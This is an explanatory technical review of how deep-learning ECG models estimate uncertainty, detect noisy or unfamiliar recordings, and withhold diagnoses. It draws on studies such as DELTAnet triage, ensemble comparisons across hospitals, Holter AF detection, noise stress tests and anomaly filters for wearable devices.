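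The link with disagreement is also weak evidence that the score would flag unfamiliar diseases. The most valuable ECG to refer would be one that the network cannot interpret but any cardiologist can. Cardiologists would agree about such a recording, so a score that mainly tracked their disagreement would miss it.

### A triage model tested on 1,061 patients

*Automatic Triage of 12‐Lead ECGs Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same group's earlier triage network, now called DELTAnet. The group trained it on 336,835 ECGs from 142,040 patients. It sorts each ECG into one of four classes by how soon a cardiologist should see it: normal, abnormal but not acute, subacute, and acute.

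In a prospective study published in 2024, the group ran DELTAnet on ECGs from 1,061 adults who attended the emergency room, pre-operative screening or another non-cardiology department of the Utrecht hospital in October 2019. The treating physicians did not see its output. The researchers compared each triage class with the patient's final diagnosis, which also took into account blood tests, earlier ECGs and coronary imaging. Averaged over all pairs of classes, the AUC was 0.96 for DELTAnet and 0.78 for the conventional software built into the hospital's ECG machines.

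DELTAnet classed 82 ECGs as acute. The reported rates imply that 22 of these were truly acute and that it missed one other acute case, a patient with unstable angina. A sensitivity of 22 out of 23 is high, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to almost 100%. Nearly three quarters of the acute warnings were false, though they came from only 6% of the ECGs.

The group concluded that DELTAnet is safe to use for triage in these departments, but that conclusion does not cover poor-quality ECGs. The researchers excluded 48 of the 1,061 patients (4.5%) because the physician reading the ECG had judged its quality insufficient. DELTAnet has no input filter of its own and assigns one of its four classes to any signal.

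The gap matters because, under the proposed system, nobody from cardiology would review an ECG that DELTAnet classed as normal. A cardiologist or cardiology resident currently reads every ECG from these departments within 24 hours. A noisy recording classed as normal would no longer get the check that removed it from the study. The 48 excluded patients outnumber the acute cases by two to one, so a few errors among them could change the result. If three of them had acute disease and DELTAnet classed all three as normal, its sensitivity would fall from 96% to 85%.

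The study also did not test other kinds of unfamiliar input. All the ECGs came from one hospital and one model of ECG machine. DELTAnet gave no uncertainty score in this study, although the group had published its comparison of uncertainty methods three years earlier. The researchers list uncertainty estimation and a randomised trial as work still to be done. Two of them co-founded a company that has licensed the algorithm.

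Physicians did not see the output, so the study also could not show how they would act on it. Of the 529 patients whose ECGs DELTAnet classed as normal, 34 had their care changed after a cardiologist was consulted. The researchers argue that none of the 34 would have been overlooked, since symptoms or medical history had prompted the consultation, but this assumes that a physician would still call a cardiologist after seeing a "normal" result.

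### Several diagnoses in one ECG

In *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) gave each diagnosis its own probability, as the Technion model does, so that one ECG could receive several diagnoses. They point out that Elul and colleagues never evaluated the Technion model on a dataset with multiple diagnoses per recording.

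Barandas and colleagues trained their models on the same public Chinese collection that the Utrecht group used, holding back 687 of its 6,871 recordings for testing. They also tested the models on 4,301 ECGs from Emory University in Georgia, United States, and 20,214 from PTB-XL, a large German collection. The models covered the nine labels that all three sources share, including normal rhythm, AF, extra beats and blocks in the heart's conduction system.

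All five methods used the network design that won a Chinese ECG competition in 2018. The baseline was a single network. Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation both reused that network, running it 15 times per ECG. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and draws a set of weights from it for each run. The deep ensemble and the bootstrap ensemble each consisted of 15 networks. In the bootstrap ensemble, each network learned from a different random resample of the training ECGs.

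To get one uncertainty score per ECG, the researchers added up the uncertainties for the nine labels. This is simple, but high uncertainty about one label can produce the same total as mild uncertainty about all nine, and a clinician would probably want to know which it was.

### Performance and calibration at other hospitals

Every method performed worse on data from elsewhere. The table gives the F1 score and the expected calibration error for each method. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A lower calibration error is better.

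| Method | F1, China | F1, Georgia | Calibration error, China | Calibration error, Georgia | Calibration error, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.826 | 0.715 | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.833 | 0.699 | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.830 | 0.715 | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.856 | 0.736 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.851 | 0.718 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.062 |

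The drop on the German data was at first much larger, with an F1 score of only 0.559 for the deep ensemble, partly because the two datasets used a label differently. In the Chinese data, "normal sinus rhythm" meant a normal ECG, while in the German data it also covered ECGs with a normal rhythm but some other abnormality. When Barandas and colleagues kept only the German ECGs whose labels had the Chinese meaning, the score rose to 0.699, so nearly half of the apparent drop had little to do with how the model read the trace. They used this restricted set from then on. An uncertainty score could not have revealed the problem, because the mismatch was in the reference diagnoses.

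Comparing whole groups of ECGs did reveal it. For each label, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, to measure how far the network's internal features for the test ECGs had moved from those for the training ECGs. The labels whose features had moved furthest also had the largest drops in performance, with a correlation of −0.92, and the German normal-rhythm label stood out. A hospital could use the same method to audit a model before adopting it, but would first need a batch of its own ECGs labeled with diagnoses.

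The rest of the drop reflects both the change of hospital and unseen diseases, because half the outside ECGs had at least one diagnosis that was not among the nine. Adding a second source to the training data helped only slightly. The deep ensemble's F1 score rose from 0.736 to 0.741 in Georgia when the training data included German ECGs, and from 0.699 to 0.728 in Germany when it included Georgia ECGs.

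Calibration followed a different pattern from performance. The single network's calibration error more than doubled outside China, and the Laplace approximation did not reduce this increase. Monte Carlo dropout was the worst calibrated of the five methods on the Chinese test set but the best on the German data. Averaging many runs tends to pull probabilities towards the middle, which may improve calibration on a dataset where the network is wrong more often. If so, dropout's good calibration in Germany would partly be a coincidence, and a hospital with a smaller drop in accuracy might not see it.

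The scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Measured by the deep ensemble's ordinary probability, the average uncertainty of correctly and incorrectly diagnosed ECGs differed by 1.49 standard deviations on the Chinese data, 1.10 in Georgia and 0.88 in Germany. On the Chinese data, this probability ranked errors better than all the more elaborate scores. Epistemic scores did better at the outside hospitals, and those from ensembles held up best.

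### Detecting diseases absent from training

To test novel inputs, Barandas and colleagues used 2,214 German ECGs showing a recent or old heart attack and 1,553 showing hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart's chambers. Neither condition was among the nine labels, and they removed any ECG that also had a familiar diagnosis. The AUCs below show how well each uncertainty score separated these ECGs from the Chinese test set.

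| Method and score | Heart attack | Hypertrophy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, ordinary probability | 0.758 | 0.702 |
| Single network, isolation forest | 0.524 | 0.617 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, total | 0.767 | 0.717 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| Laplace approximation, epistemic | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.794 | 0.764 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.751 | 0.787 |
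| Bootstrap ensemble, epistemic | 0.764 | 0.794 |

With Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic uncertainty detected unseen diseases no better than guessing, although in theory it is the right measure for them. The isolation forest, which flags inputs that are easy to separate from the rest, was designed for this kind of task but also did poorly, as did two other general-purpose detectors. Barandas and colleagues suggest that the task is harder than the usual tests of such detectors because an ECG with an unseen disease still looks much like other ECGs. Ensembles did best, but for heart attacks, the AUC with 15 networks was only about 0.04 higher than with the ordinary probability from a single network.

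Even these figures may overstate performance, because the unfamiliar ECGs were German and the familiar ones Chinese, so a score could separate them partly by differences in recorder, filter or population. Ibrahim and colleagues designed a cleaner test that takes both groups from PTB-XL and excludes from training every record with the hidden diagnosis, even if it also has a familiar one.

Barandas and colleagues set one fixed limit on the deep ensemble's uncertainty. The software withheld answers for 21% of the Chinese test ECGs, 32% of the German ECGs in the main test, 63% of the German ECGs with heart attacks, and 67% of those with hypertrophy. The change of source accounts for some of the increase, but the unseen diseases appear to account for more. Still, the software gave answers for about 810 of the 2,214 heart-attack ECGs, and none of those answers could include the right diagnosis.

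### The cost of withholding answers

The limit in that experiment was the uncertainty level that 15% of the training ECGs exceeded. Even for new patients from the same source, it withheld more than 15% of ECGs, probably because a network is more certain about recordings it has trained on. Developers can predict the workload better by setting the limit on ECGs kept out of training.

The table shows the limit's effect per 1,000 ECGs. The numbers are calculated from the rates Barandas and colleagues report for the deep ensemble, with the variance between its networks as the uncertainty score.

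| Test data | Answers withheld | Errors among them | Errors that remain | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 207 | 113 | 84 | 20% | 11% |
| Georgia | 385 | 229 | 117 | 35% | 19% |
| Germany | 317 | 214 | 172 | 39% | 25% |

Withholding nearly halved the error rate in China and Georgia. In Georgia, it raised the F1 score on the answered ECGs to 0.844, close to the model's 0.856 in China without withholding. To reach that score, the model would have to leave 385 of every 1,000 ECGs to a clinician, although its answers would have been correct for 156 of those. The benefit was smallest in Germany, where the model made the most errors and a quarter of its answers were still wrong after withholding.

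A hospital can count withheld answers without knowing any of the correct diagnoses, and a rate well above the expected one suggests that the model is receiving unfamiliar data. The referred ECGs can also serve as new training data once a clinician has read them. Barandas and colleagues retrained the ensemble on the outside ECGs with the highest uncertainty, 400 at a time. After about 2,000 ECGs, its performance approached its level on the Chinese data. Retraining on randomly chosen ECGs also improved performance, but more slowly.

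### From the clinic to the home

A change of recording equipment poses a related problem. *From clinic to couch* (Jabareen, Charité hospital, Berlin, 2026) describes a model trained on three types of ECG: standard recordings from clinics, long-term recordings of 24 hours or more, and short recordings that patients make at home with fewer, non-standard leads. The test set contained 1,000 home ECGs, half with AF and half with a normal rhythm. Accuracy rose from 91.7% (83 errors) to 94.8% (52 errors) when the training data included a larger share of home ECGs.

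Monte Carlo dropout consistently gave higher uncertainty for types of ECG that were scarce in the model's training data, as it should. This is compatible with the method's failure to detect heart attacks and hypertrophy, because a change of leads and equipment alters the whole trace, whereas an unseen disease may alter only part of it. A rise in average uncertainty across a group of recordings also doesn't show that uncertainty is higher for the ones the model gets wrong. Deferral depends on that difference, which here means whether the 83 misread ECGs had higher scores than the 917 others.

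### Which rankings carry over

The most consistent result is the advantage of an ensemble over a single network, found in both hospital comparisons and in earlier work on dataset shift by Ovadia and colleagues. Barandas and colleagues consider their conclusions similar to those of the Utrecht group, but the agreement is only partial because they tested neither of the two methods that performed best in Utrecht. They left out variational inference, which needs just one network, and their ensembles lacked the auxiliary output that had helped in Utrecht.

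Monte Carlo dropout ranks much less consistently. Among the five methods in the second comparison, it was best or worst calibrated depending on the hospital. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026), a study of heart sounds, suggests that its ranking also depends on the network's design. The study compares dropout with ensembles in two models that detect heart murmurs in noisy recordings. Ensembles had the lower calibration error in one model (0.314 against 0.328), while dropout had the lower error in the other (0.210 against 0.222). Each order held for every type and level of noise tested. Switching models changed the error by about 0.1, roughly eight times as much as switching between dropout and ensembles.

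Rankings can also depend on how researchers convert different scores to a common scale. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) compares eight methods on optical pulse recordings, which many wearables make, with AF detection as one of the tasks. Some of the methods produce a probability and others a different type of output, so the researchers had to propose conversions before they could compare reliability.

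These comparisons should include scores that require less computation. *Prediction of certainty in artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography* describes a single network that reads a ten-second ECG through a sliding five-second window and uses the spread of its answers as the measure of uncertainty. The network predicted sex correctly for 99.2% of patients in the tenth with the narrowest spread, but for only 65.4% in the tenth with the widest. The score also worked on PTB-XL, which came from a different source than the training data. However, sex is an easier test than a diagnosis because the reference answer is rarely in dispute and does not change during the recording. If AF begins halfway through an ECG, the network's answers should differ between windows, and a wide spread would then reflect the disease rather than a poor prediction.

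An ensemble is a reasonable starting point for a developer if it beats the ordinary probability on the intended task by enough to justify the extra computation. Published rankings cannot replace testing this on ECGs from the hospital and recorder where the model will run. The test should also include poor-quality recordings, which the DELTAnet study left out.

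## Noisy recordings: atrial fibrillation detection in intensive care and Holter monitoring

Poor-quality recordings are common in intensive care and in Holter monitoring, which continues through a day of ordinary movement. An uncertainty score helps there only if it rises when the trace becomes unreadable. In a study at Kingston General Hospital in Canada, noisy segments had higher uncertainty scores on average than clean ones, but the published results don't rule out a large overlap between the two. Researchers can run more controlled tests by adding noise to clean ECGs, although these tests usually give a model credit for classifying recordings that a clinician would decline to interpret.

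### Segments that clinicians declined to label

Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, took one random ten-second segment from the bedside monitor of each of 984 intensive care patients. Two critical care physicians labelled the rhythms, and a third settled disagreements. The physicians labelled 746 segments as sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, and 123 as atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter. They declined to label 87 segments (9%), citing noise or an unclear trace for 85 of them. The remaining 28 segments showed other rhythms.

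In a second round, a physician marked 263 segments (27%) as noisy because artifacts or baseline drift affected at least a quarter of each. The physicians had therefore named a rhythm in at least 176 noisy segments, twice the number of segments they had declined to label. A model that withheld its answer for every noisy segment would send clinicians many segments that software might have read correctly.

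Few studies record such refusals. The DELTAnet researchers, for example, excluded the ECGs that a physician had judged too poor to read. Refusals are probably the best available reference for when a model should withhold a diagnosis, but they depend on the setting. The Kingston physicians saw isolated ten-second segments, whereas a clinician at the bedside could wait for a cleaner signal.

### Training on machine-made labels

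The team used the physicians' labels only for testing. To obtain training labels, they first trained a labelling network on a public collection of diagnostic ECGs recorded outside intensive care. They then used this network to classify 84,614 other Kingston segments as sinus rhythm or AF, and trained new networks on the labelled segments. They had removed training segments with a disconnected sensor but had not checked for other noise. Because the labelling network could output only sinus rhythm or AF, it also assigned a rhythm to any segment that a physician would have found unreadable.

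Many of these labels must have been wrong. The labelling network labelled 34% of the training segments as AF, while the physicians found AF in 14% of the test segments that had one of the two rhythms. On the test segments, more than half of its AF diagnoses were false. The team therefore trained one version with confident learning, a method that regularly compares the labels with the predictions of the network being trained and drops those that look mistaken.

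They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and with test-time augmentation, which blanks out a random 10% of the signal several times and measures how much the probability changes. Chen and colleagues treat dropout as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and augmentation as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Both methods also average several predictions, which can change the diagnosis itself:

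| Network | F1, one prediction | F1, both methods | Calibration error, one prediction | Calibration error, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling network | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Trained on all machine-made labels | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Trained with confident learning | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Even the best version missed 23% of AF segments, and 41% of its AF diagnoses were false. The training data also included segments from patients in the test set, so performance on new patients could be lower.

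### How well uncertainty separated the noisy segments

For all three networks, uncertainty was significantly higher for noisy segments than for clean ones (p < 2 × 10⁻⁹). With nearly 1,000 segments, however, even a weak score with an AUC of about 0.63 could produce a p-value that small. Chen and colleagues do not report the AUC or the share of noisy segments that a given uncertainty limit would catch, so it is unclear whether the score is good enough to use.

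The probabilities were less reliable on noisy segments. For the two networks trained on Kingston data, calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 on these segments, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 overall.

With test-time augmentation, the uncertainty of the 87 unlabelled segments differed significantly from that of the labelled segments. With dropout, alone or in combination, it differed from that of sinus rhythm but apparently not from that of AF. In that case, an uncertainty limit strict enough to withhold these unreadable segments would also withhold many of the AF segments the model is meant to find.

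Chen and colleagues call the unlabelled segments "out-of-distribution". Nearly all of these segments were unlabelled because of noise, although the paper's introduction refers to out-of-distribution rhythms. The team left out the 28 segments with other rhythms, such as those produced by a pacemaker, because there were too few to analyse. The researchers acknowledge that the study therefore does not show whether uncertainty rises for an unfamiliar rhythm.

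### Eleven methods on Holter recordings

A 24-hour Holter recording contains 8,640 ten-second segments, far more than a cardiologist can check one by one. In *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*, Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026) compared 11 uncertainty methods with a plain network on Holter recordings. They trained the models on two public Holter collections and kept a third, with 23 patients, for testing only.

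Two of the methods are versions of the deep ensemble that need fewer computing resources. In a batch ensemble, four networks share one large set of weights, and each network rescales those weights with a small set of its own. A packed ensemble divides a single network into four smaller ones that run side by side. The table shows how networks trained on one of the collections performed, first on other patients from that collection and then on the 23 outside patients.

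| Method | Sensitivity, same source | Specificity, same source | Calibration error, same source | Sensitivity, outside | Specificity, outside | Calibration error, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.230 | 0.893 | 0.752 | 0.159 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.826 | 0.978 | 0.095 | 0.887 | 0.602 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.834 | 0.978 | 0.092 | 0.895 | 0.604 | 0.141 |
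| Snapshot ensemble | 0.915 | 0.978 | 0.061 | 0.894 | 0.648 | 0.081 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.951 | 0.988 | 0.020 | 0.872 | 0.632 | 0.098 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.007 | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.097 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.923 | 0.946 | 0.089 | 0.895 | 0.756 | 0.152 |

Rahman and colleagues favour the packed and batch ensembles. The same-source results support this choice, but the outside results are much less clear. The packed ensemble wrongly reported AF in 42% of the outside segments without it, about 17,600 false alarms compared with 10,400 for the plain network. The plain network also had a higher F1 score on the outside data than ten of the 11 methods, and the other, the Laplace approximation, beat it by only 0.003.

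The packed ensemble still had the highest AUC on the outside data, 0.944 against 0.911 for the plain network. It ranked the segments well, but its cut-off for reporting AF was wrong for the new source. A hospital could choose a better cut-off using its own labelled recordings. A new cut-off would not be enough for the ordinary deep ensemble, whose AUC of 0.873 was below the plain network's. The advantage ensembles had on 12-lead hospital ECGs did not carry over here.

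The packed ensemble took a quarter of the deep ensemble's computing time and had 7% as many weights. On a graphics processor, it would cut the time to process a 24-hour recording from about 1.1 seconds to 0.3, which hardly matters in a hospital but could matter on a wearable device. Using more than four networks brought almost no further improvement.

The team also withheld answers when the probability of the chosen class fell below a limit, which they varied from 0.55 to 0.95. Higher limits improved the F1 score. The packed and batch ensembles withheld the fewest answers, which Rahman and colleagues count as an advantage. That was true on the same-source data, where nearly all the packed ensemble's answers were right, but they do not report how many answers this ensemble withheld on the outside data, where there was much more reason to withhold them.

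For their noise test, the team added white noise, random fluctuations spread evenly across all frequencies. The packed ensemble kept the highest F1 score, but they did not report whether any method's uncertainty rose. They left out baseline drift, mains interference and muscle noise, arguing that standard filters largely remove them. That is fair for the first two, but muscle noise overlaps with the ECG in frequency. White noise also poorly imitates the noise from an electrode moving against the skin.

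### The noise stress test

A noise stress test uses noise recorded from people. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, which dates from work published in 1984, contains three half-hour recordings from physically active volunteers. The researchers placed the electrodes on the volunteers' limbs in positions where the ECG was not visible. One recording contains mostly baseline drift, another mostly muscle noise, and the last mostly electrode movement. Software scales the noise and adds it to a clean ECG:

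$$y = x + \alpha n, \qquad \text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{\alpha^2 P_n}$$

Here $x$ is the clean ECG, $n$ is the noise, and $P_x$ and $P_n$ are their average powers. The tester chooses $\alpha$ to reach a particular signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels (dB). The database includes examples at 24 dB, where the ECG has about 250 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB, where the two are equal, and at −6 dB, where the noise has four times the power of the ECG. Rahman and colleagues stopped at 9.6 dB, where the ECG still has nine times the power of the noise.

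The test keeps the heartbeats the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from the noise. Researchers can also combine any rhythm with any type of noise and find the noise level at which a model begins to fail. PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing*, a guide to the method, argues that most troublesome noise is additive and that the volunteers' recordings closely resemble noise in ordinary portable ECGs. It acknowledges that the added noise may still differ from noise in clinical practice and that some noise is not additive. For example, the ECG disappears when an electrode loses contact.

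Three recordings are a small supply of noise for training and testing modern networks. In *Model Capacity and the Limits of Reconstruction Metrics in ECG and sEMG*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) studied networks that remove noise. In one standard test, training reused each stretch of noise about 80 times on average. A network with 40,262 weights performed worse than one with 6,532, and for drift and muscle noise the gap widened as the researchers reduced the supply of training noise. The larger network had probably memorised features of the recordings. For the same reason, a diagnostic model trained and tested on the same noise could look more robust than it is.

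Adding noise at random also removes the link between noise and the patient's condition. At Kingston, AF segments were noisy more often than sinus rhythm segments. According to the PhysioNet guide, physical activity tends to cause both noise and temporary shortages of blood to the heart muscle. A model that gives no result during exercise may therefore miss the disease when it is most likely to appear.

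The most serious limitation for uncertainty research is that the database's reference labels come from the clean ECG, so the correct answer is known even when noise makes the trace unreadable. At −6 dB, a model therefore gets credit for a lucky guess but none for withholding its answer. To test withholding, researchers could show the noisy versions to clinicians and record which ones they decline to read.

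Another option is to use recordings that were noisy when made. *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) uses PTB-XL's notes on drift, static, bursts of noise and electrode problems. It compares an existing network's accuracy on ECGs with such notes with its accuracy on equally large random samples without them. This noise is real, but the groups contain different patients, and the absence of a note does not guarantee a clean trace.

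### Cleaning the trace and estimating the risk

Software can also try to remove the noise before anyone reads the ECG, but the cleaned trace may look convincing even where it is unreliable. *TrustFlow-ECG* (Kamel and Nadeem, 2026) pairs a cleaning network with a risk network that estimates how far the cleaned trace departs from the true ECG. The risk network receives the noisy trace, the cleaned trace and the difference between them, and learns to predict a combined measure of errors in the waveform, its slopes, the detected heartbeats and the heart rate.

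Kamel and Nadeem tested the system on 4,000 ten-second segments with added noise at 0 to 20 dB. They counted a segment as a failure if its true risk exceeded the 80th percentile of the validation segments. The risk estimate detected failures with an AUC of 0.91. Withholding the 20% of segments with the highest estimated risk raised the F1 score for detecting heartbeats from 0.878 to 0.918 and reduced the average heart-rate error from 6.3 to 4.9 beats per minute. On PTB-XL recordings with the same kinds of added noise, the AUC was 0.87, and the heart-rate error fell from 10.5 to 9.3.

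A risk network given only the noisy trace reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for one given only the cleaned trace. Cleaning evidently hides much of the evidence that the result is unreliable, so a clinician who reviews a cleaned ECG should also see the original. Ranking segments by their exact noise level, which would be unknown in practice, gave an AUC of 0.80. Segments with equally strong noise can therefore differ considerably in how well software can clean them.

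Kamel and Nadeem could calculate the true risk only because they had the clean originals. They leave naturally noisy recordings, which have no clean version, to future work. Their 4,000 segments came from only eight recordings, but their confidence intervals treat the segments as independent and are therefore too narrow. They did not test whether cleaning preserves a diagnosis. Because P waves are small, a cleaning network could erase them, creating a false sign of AF, or invent them, hiding a real one, with little effect on the measured risk.

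Cleaning may also bring little benefit to modern diagnostic networks. Bindra and Panwar trained and tested a network on PTB-XL with and without cleaning, adding no noise of their own. Its AUC was 0.929 with cleaning and 0.931 without. With cleaning, simpler software that uses hand-designed measurements improved slightly, from 0.867 to 0.877.

### Why a noise-tolerant model can be confident

Developers often add noise to training recordings so that a model copes better with it. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) tested this with noise at 5 to 10 dB in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*. A network trained on clean ECGs lost up to about 0.2 in F1 score when tested on noisy ones, while training on noisy ECGs reduced the loss to about 0.05 or less. They measured accuracy, but a model that tolerates noise well may also give confident answers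 for traces that nobody can read.

The reason lies in how networks learn from labels. Suppose noise has made a group of training segments indistinguishable, and a share $q$ of them carry the label AF. If the network gives them all a probability $p$ of AF, the standard training penalty averages

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$. If 14% of the segments have AF, the network learns to give an unreadable segment a 14% probability of AF, and so an 86% probability of no AF. A rule that accepts any answer with a probability above 80% would accept this one, even though it reflects only how common AF is and not the patient's heartbeat.

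Machine-made labels can make the problem worse. If the labelling network tends to label one pattern of noise as AF, then $q$ is close to 1 for that pattern, and a new network can learn the same false rule with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles may not reveal the error, since their predictions tend to agree on patterns that were common in training. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may treat unreadable segments as familiar if its training data contained them. After using confident learning to remove suspect labels, they found fewer segments with a doubtful probability but low uncertainty, which suggests that removing these labels helps.

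In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of confidence with optical pulse signals instead of ECGs. They trained a network on wrist recordings without excluding any for poor quality, then tested it on simulated 25-second signals. When the simulated sensor shifted on the skin for 12 seconds, sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.40, but the share of answers that the software classed as uncertain rose only from 3% to 6%.

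A second detector used measures of pulse irregularity and a signal-quality score. Its sensitivity fell from 0.94 to 0.63, but its share of uncertain answers rose from 7% to 34%. The quality score may explain some of the difference between the detectors, although they also differed in other ways. The result also depends on the definition of uncertainty, because at a stricter setting the network gave more uncertain answers than the second detector.

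Noise sometimes lowers a model's confidence. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) describes a classifier whose confidence fell when the researchers added white noise or baseline drift, so the system sent more segments for detailed analysis. They did not test electrode movement, which PhysioNet considers the most troublesome type of noise.

Developers can train a model to answer "unreadable" when a recording is too noisy, much as some smartwatches can return an inconclusive result. This requires training data that people have marked as unreadable. A public collection of 8,528 single-lead ECGs from a 2017 competition already includes a class for noisy recordings. Alternatively, a separate filter can check the signal before the diagnostic model runs.

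## Screening inputs before diagnosis on a wearable device

A wearable ECG patch runs on a small battery, and methods that run the diagnostic network many times for each recording use a lot of power. An input filter is a separate model that checks each recording first. If it rejects the recording, the diagnostic network does not run. The filter could in principle catch both unreadable signals and diseases that the diagnostic network was not trained to recognize.

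In November 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues, from the chip maker NXP and two universities in Hamburg, compared such filters with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. The filters detected unusable signals very well but unseen diseases much less well. Combining a filter with a diagnostic network used far less energy than Monte Carlo dropout and produced similar or better decisions. However, the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test data. Also, rejecting an ECG helps a patient with an unseen disease only if someone then reads it.

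### How a filter learns what to accept

Developers train these filters only on recordings that the diagnostic network can handle, including those from patients with diseases it was trained to recognize. The filter gives each new recording an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the recording resembles the training data. An ECG from a patient with one of those diseases should therefore pass.

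The filter that Ibrahim and colleagues chose for their full system, Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), comes from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*. A network $\phi$ turns each recording $x$ into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Before training, the developers fix a centre $c$, for example the average of the points that the untrained network produces. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring the accepted recordings close to this centre, by minimising their average squared distance from it:

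$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2$$

The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new recording is its squared distance from the centre. If the centre is at (1, 2), a recording that lands at (1.1, 2.2) scores 0.05 and one that lands at (2, 4) scores 5. To place thousands of different ECGs near one point, the network has to rely on features that they share, so a recording without those features should land further away.

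A network could also reach a perfect training result by ignoring its input and mapping every recording to the centre, but it would then be useless as a filter. Ruff and colleagues prove that this collapse is possible if training can move the centre or the network's layers contain constant terms. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) also lists the method's lack of explanations for its decisions as a weakness. A clinician who receives a rejected ECG would see a large distance but not which part of the trace caused it.

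An autoencoder, one type of reconstruction-based filter, compresses an ECG into a few numbers, tries to rebuild the original from them, and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. This method assumes that the network can accurately rebuild only the kinds of ECG it trained on, but it may also accurately rebuild ECGs showing an unfamiliar disease. Masked anomaly detection, also reconstruction-based, replaces each time step in turn with a random value and predicts the original value from the rest of the trace, which takes 512 runs per recording. Normalising flows estimate how probable a recording is given the training data, rather than reconstructing it.

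*Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of filter, trying 100 designs of each, none with more than 512,000 weights. Diffusion models, which add noise to an ECG and then try to restore it, performed worst. They also needed too much memory for the microcontroller in the 2026 study, which left five types.

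### Detecting unseen diseases and unusable signals

To test detection of unseen diseases, the researchers used PTB-XL, which contains 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients. Each ECG has one or more of five broad labels: normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy, and changes in the T wave or the ST segment just before it. The researchers removed every ECG with a given disease label from the training data, one label at a time. They then measured whether test ECGs with that label received higher anomaly scores than the other test ECGs.

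Ibrahim and colleagues used the Brno database for unusable signals. *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)* (Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues, 2020) describes 18 single-lead recordings of at least 24 hours from 15 people going about their daily lives. Three experts graded the signal quality of selected parts and three full recordings. Ibrahim and colleagues counted a ten-second window as unusable if at least one second had the worst grade, and accepted the two better grades. No person appeared in both the training and test data.

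The uncertainty methods were not run on the noise-only task because they need a diagnostic network. With the unusable signals withheld, the training data contained only one category, so a classifier had nothing to distinguish. The table shows each method's best AUC on each task.

| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T changes | Heart attack | Unusable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
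| Deep SVDD | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Masked anomaly detection | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Normalising flow | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | not tested |

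All five filters reached an AUC of about 0.97 or more on unusable signals, while the best AUC for an unseen disease group ranged from 0.71 to 0.81. The practical difference is larger than the difference in AUC. If the scores of accepted and unsuitable recordings both follow bell curves of equal width, and the limit rejects 10% of acceptable recordings, the best method for each type of input would catch about 98% of unusable signals, 49% of hypertrophy recordings and 30% of heart attack recordings.

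Heart attacks and ST/T changes may be hard to detect because hypertrophy and conduction disturbances often alter the ST segment and T wave too. When the researchers withheld heart attacks from the training data, the filter still trained on those other diseases and may have learned to accept the altered shapes. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but have not checked which features remained in the training data.

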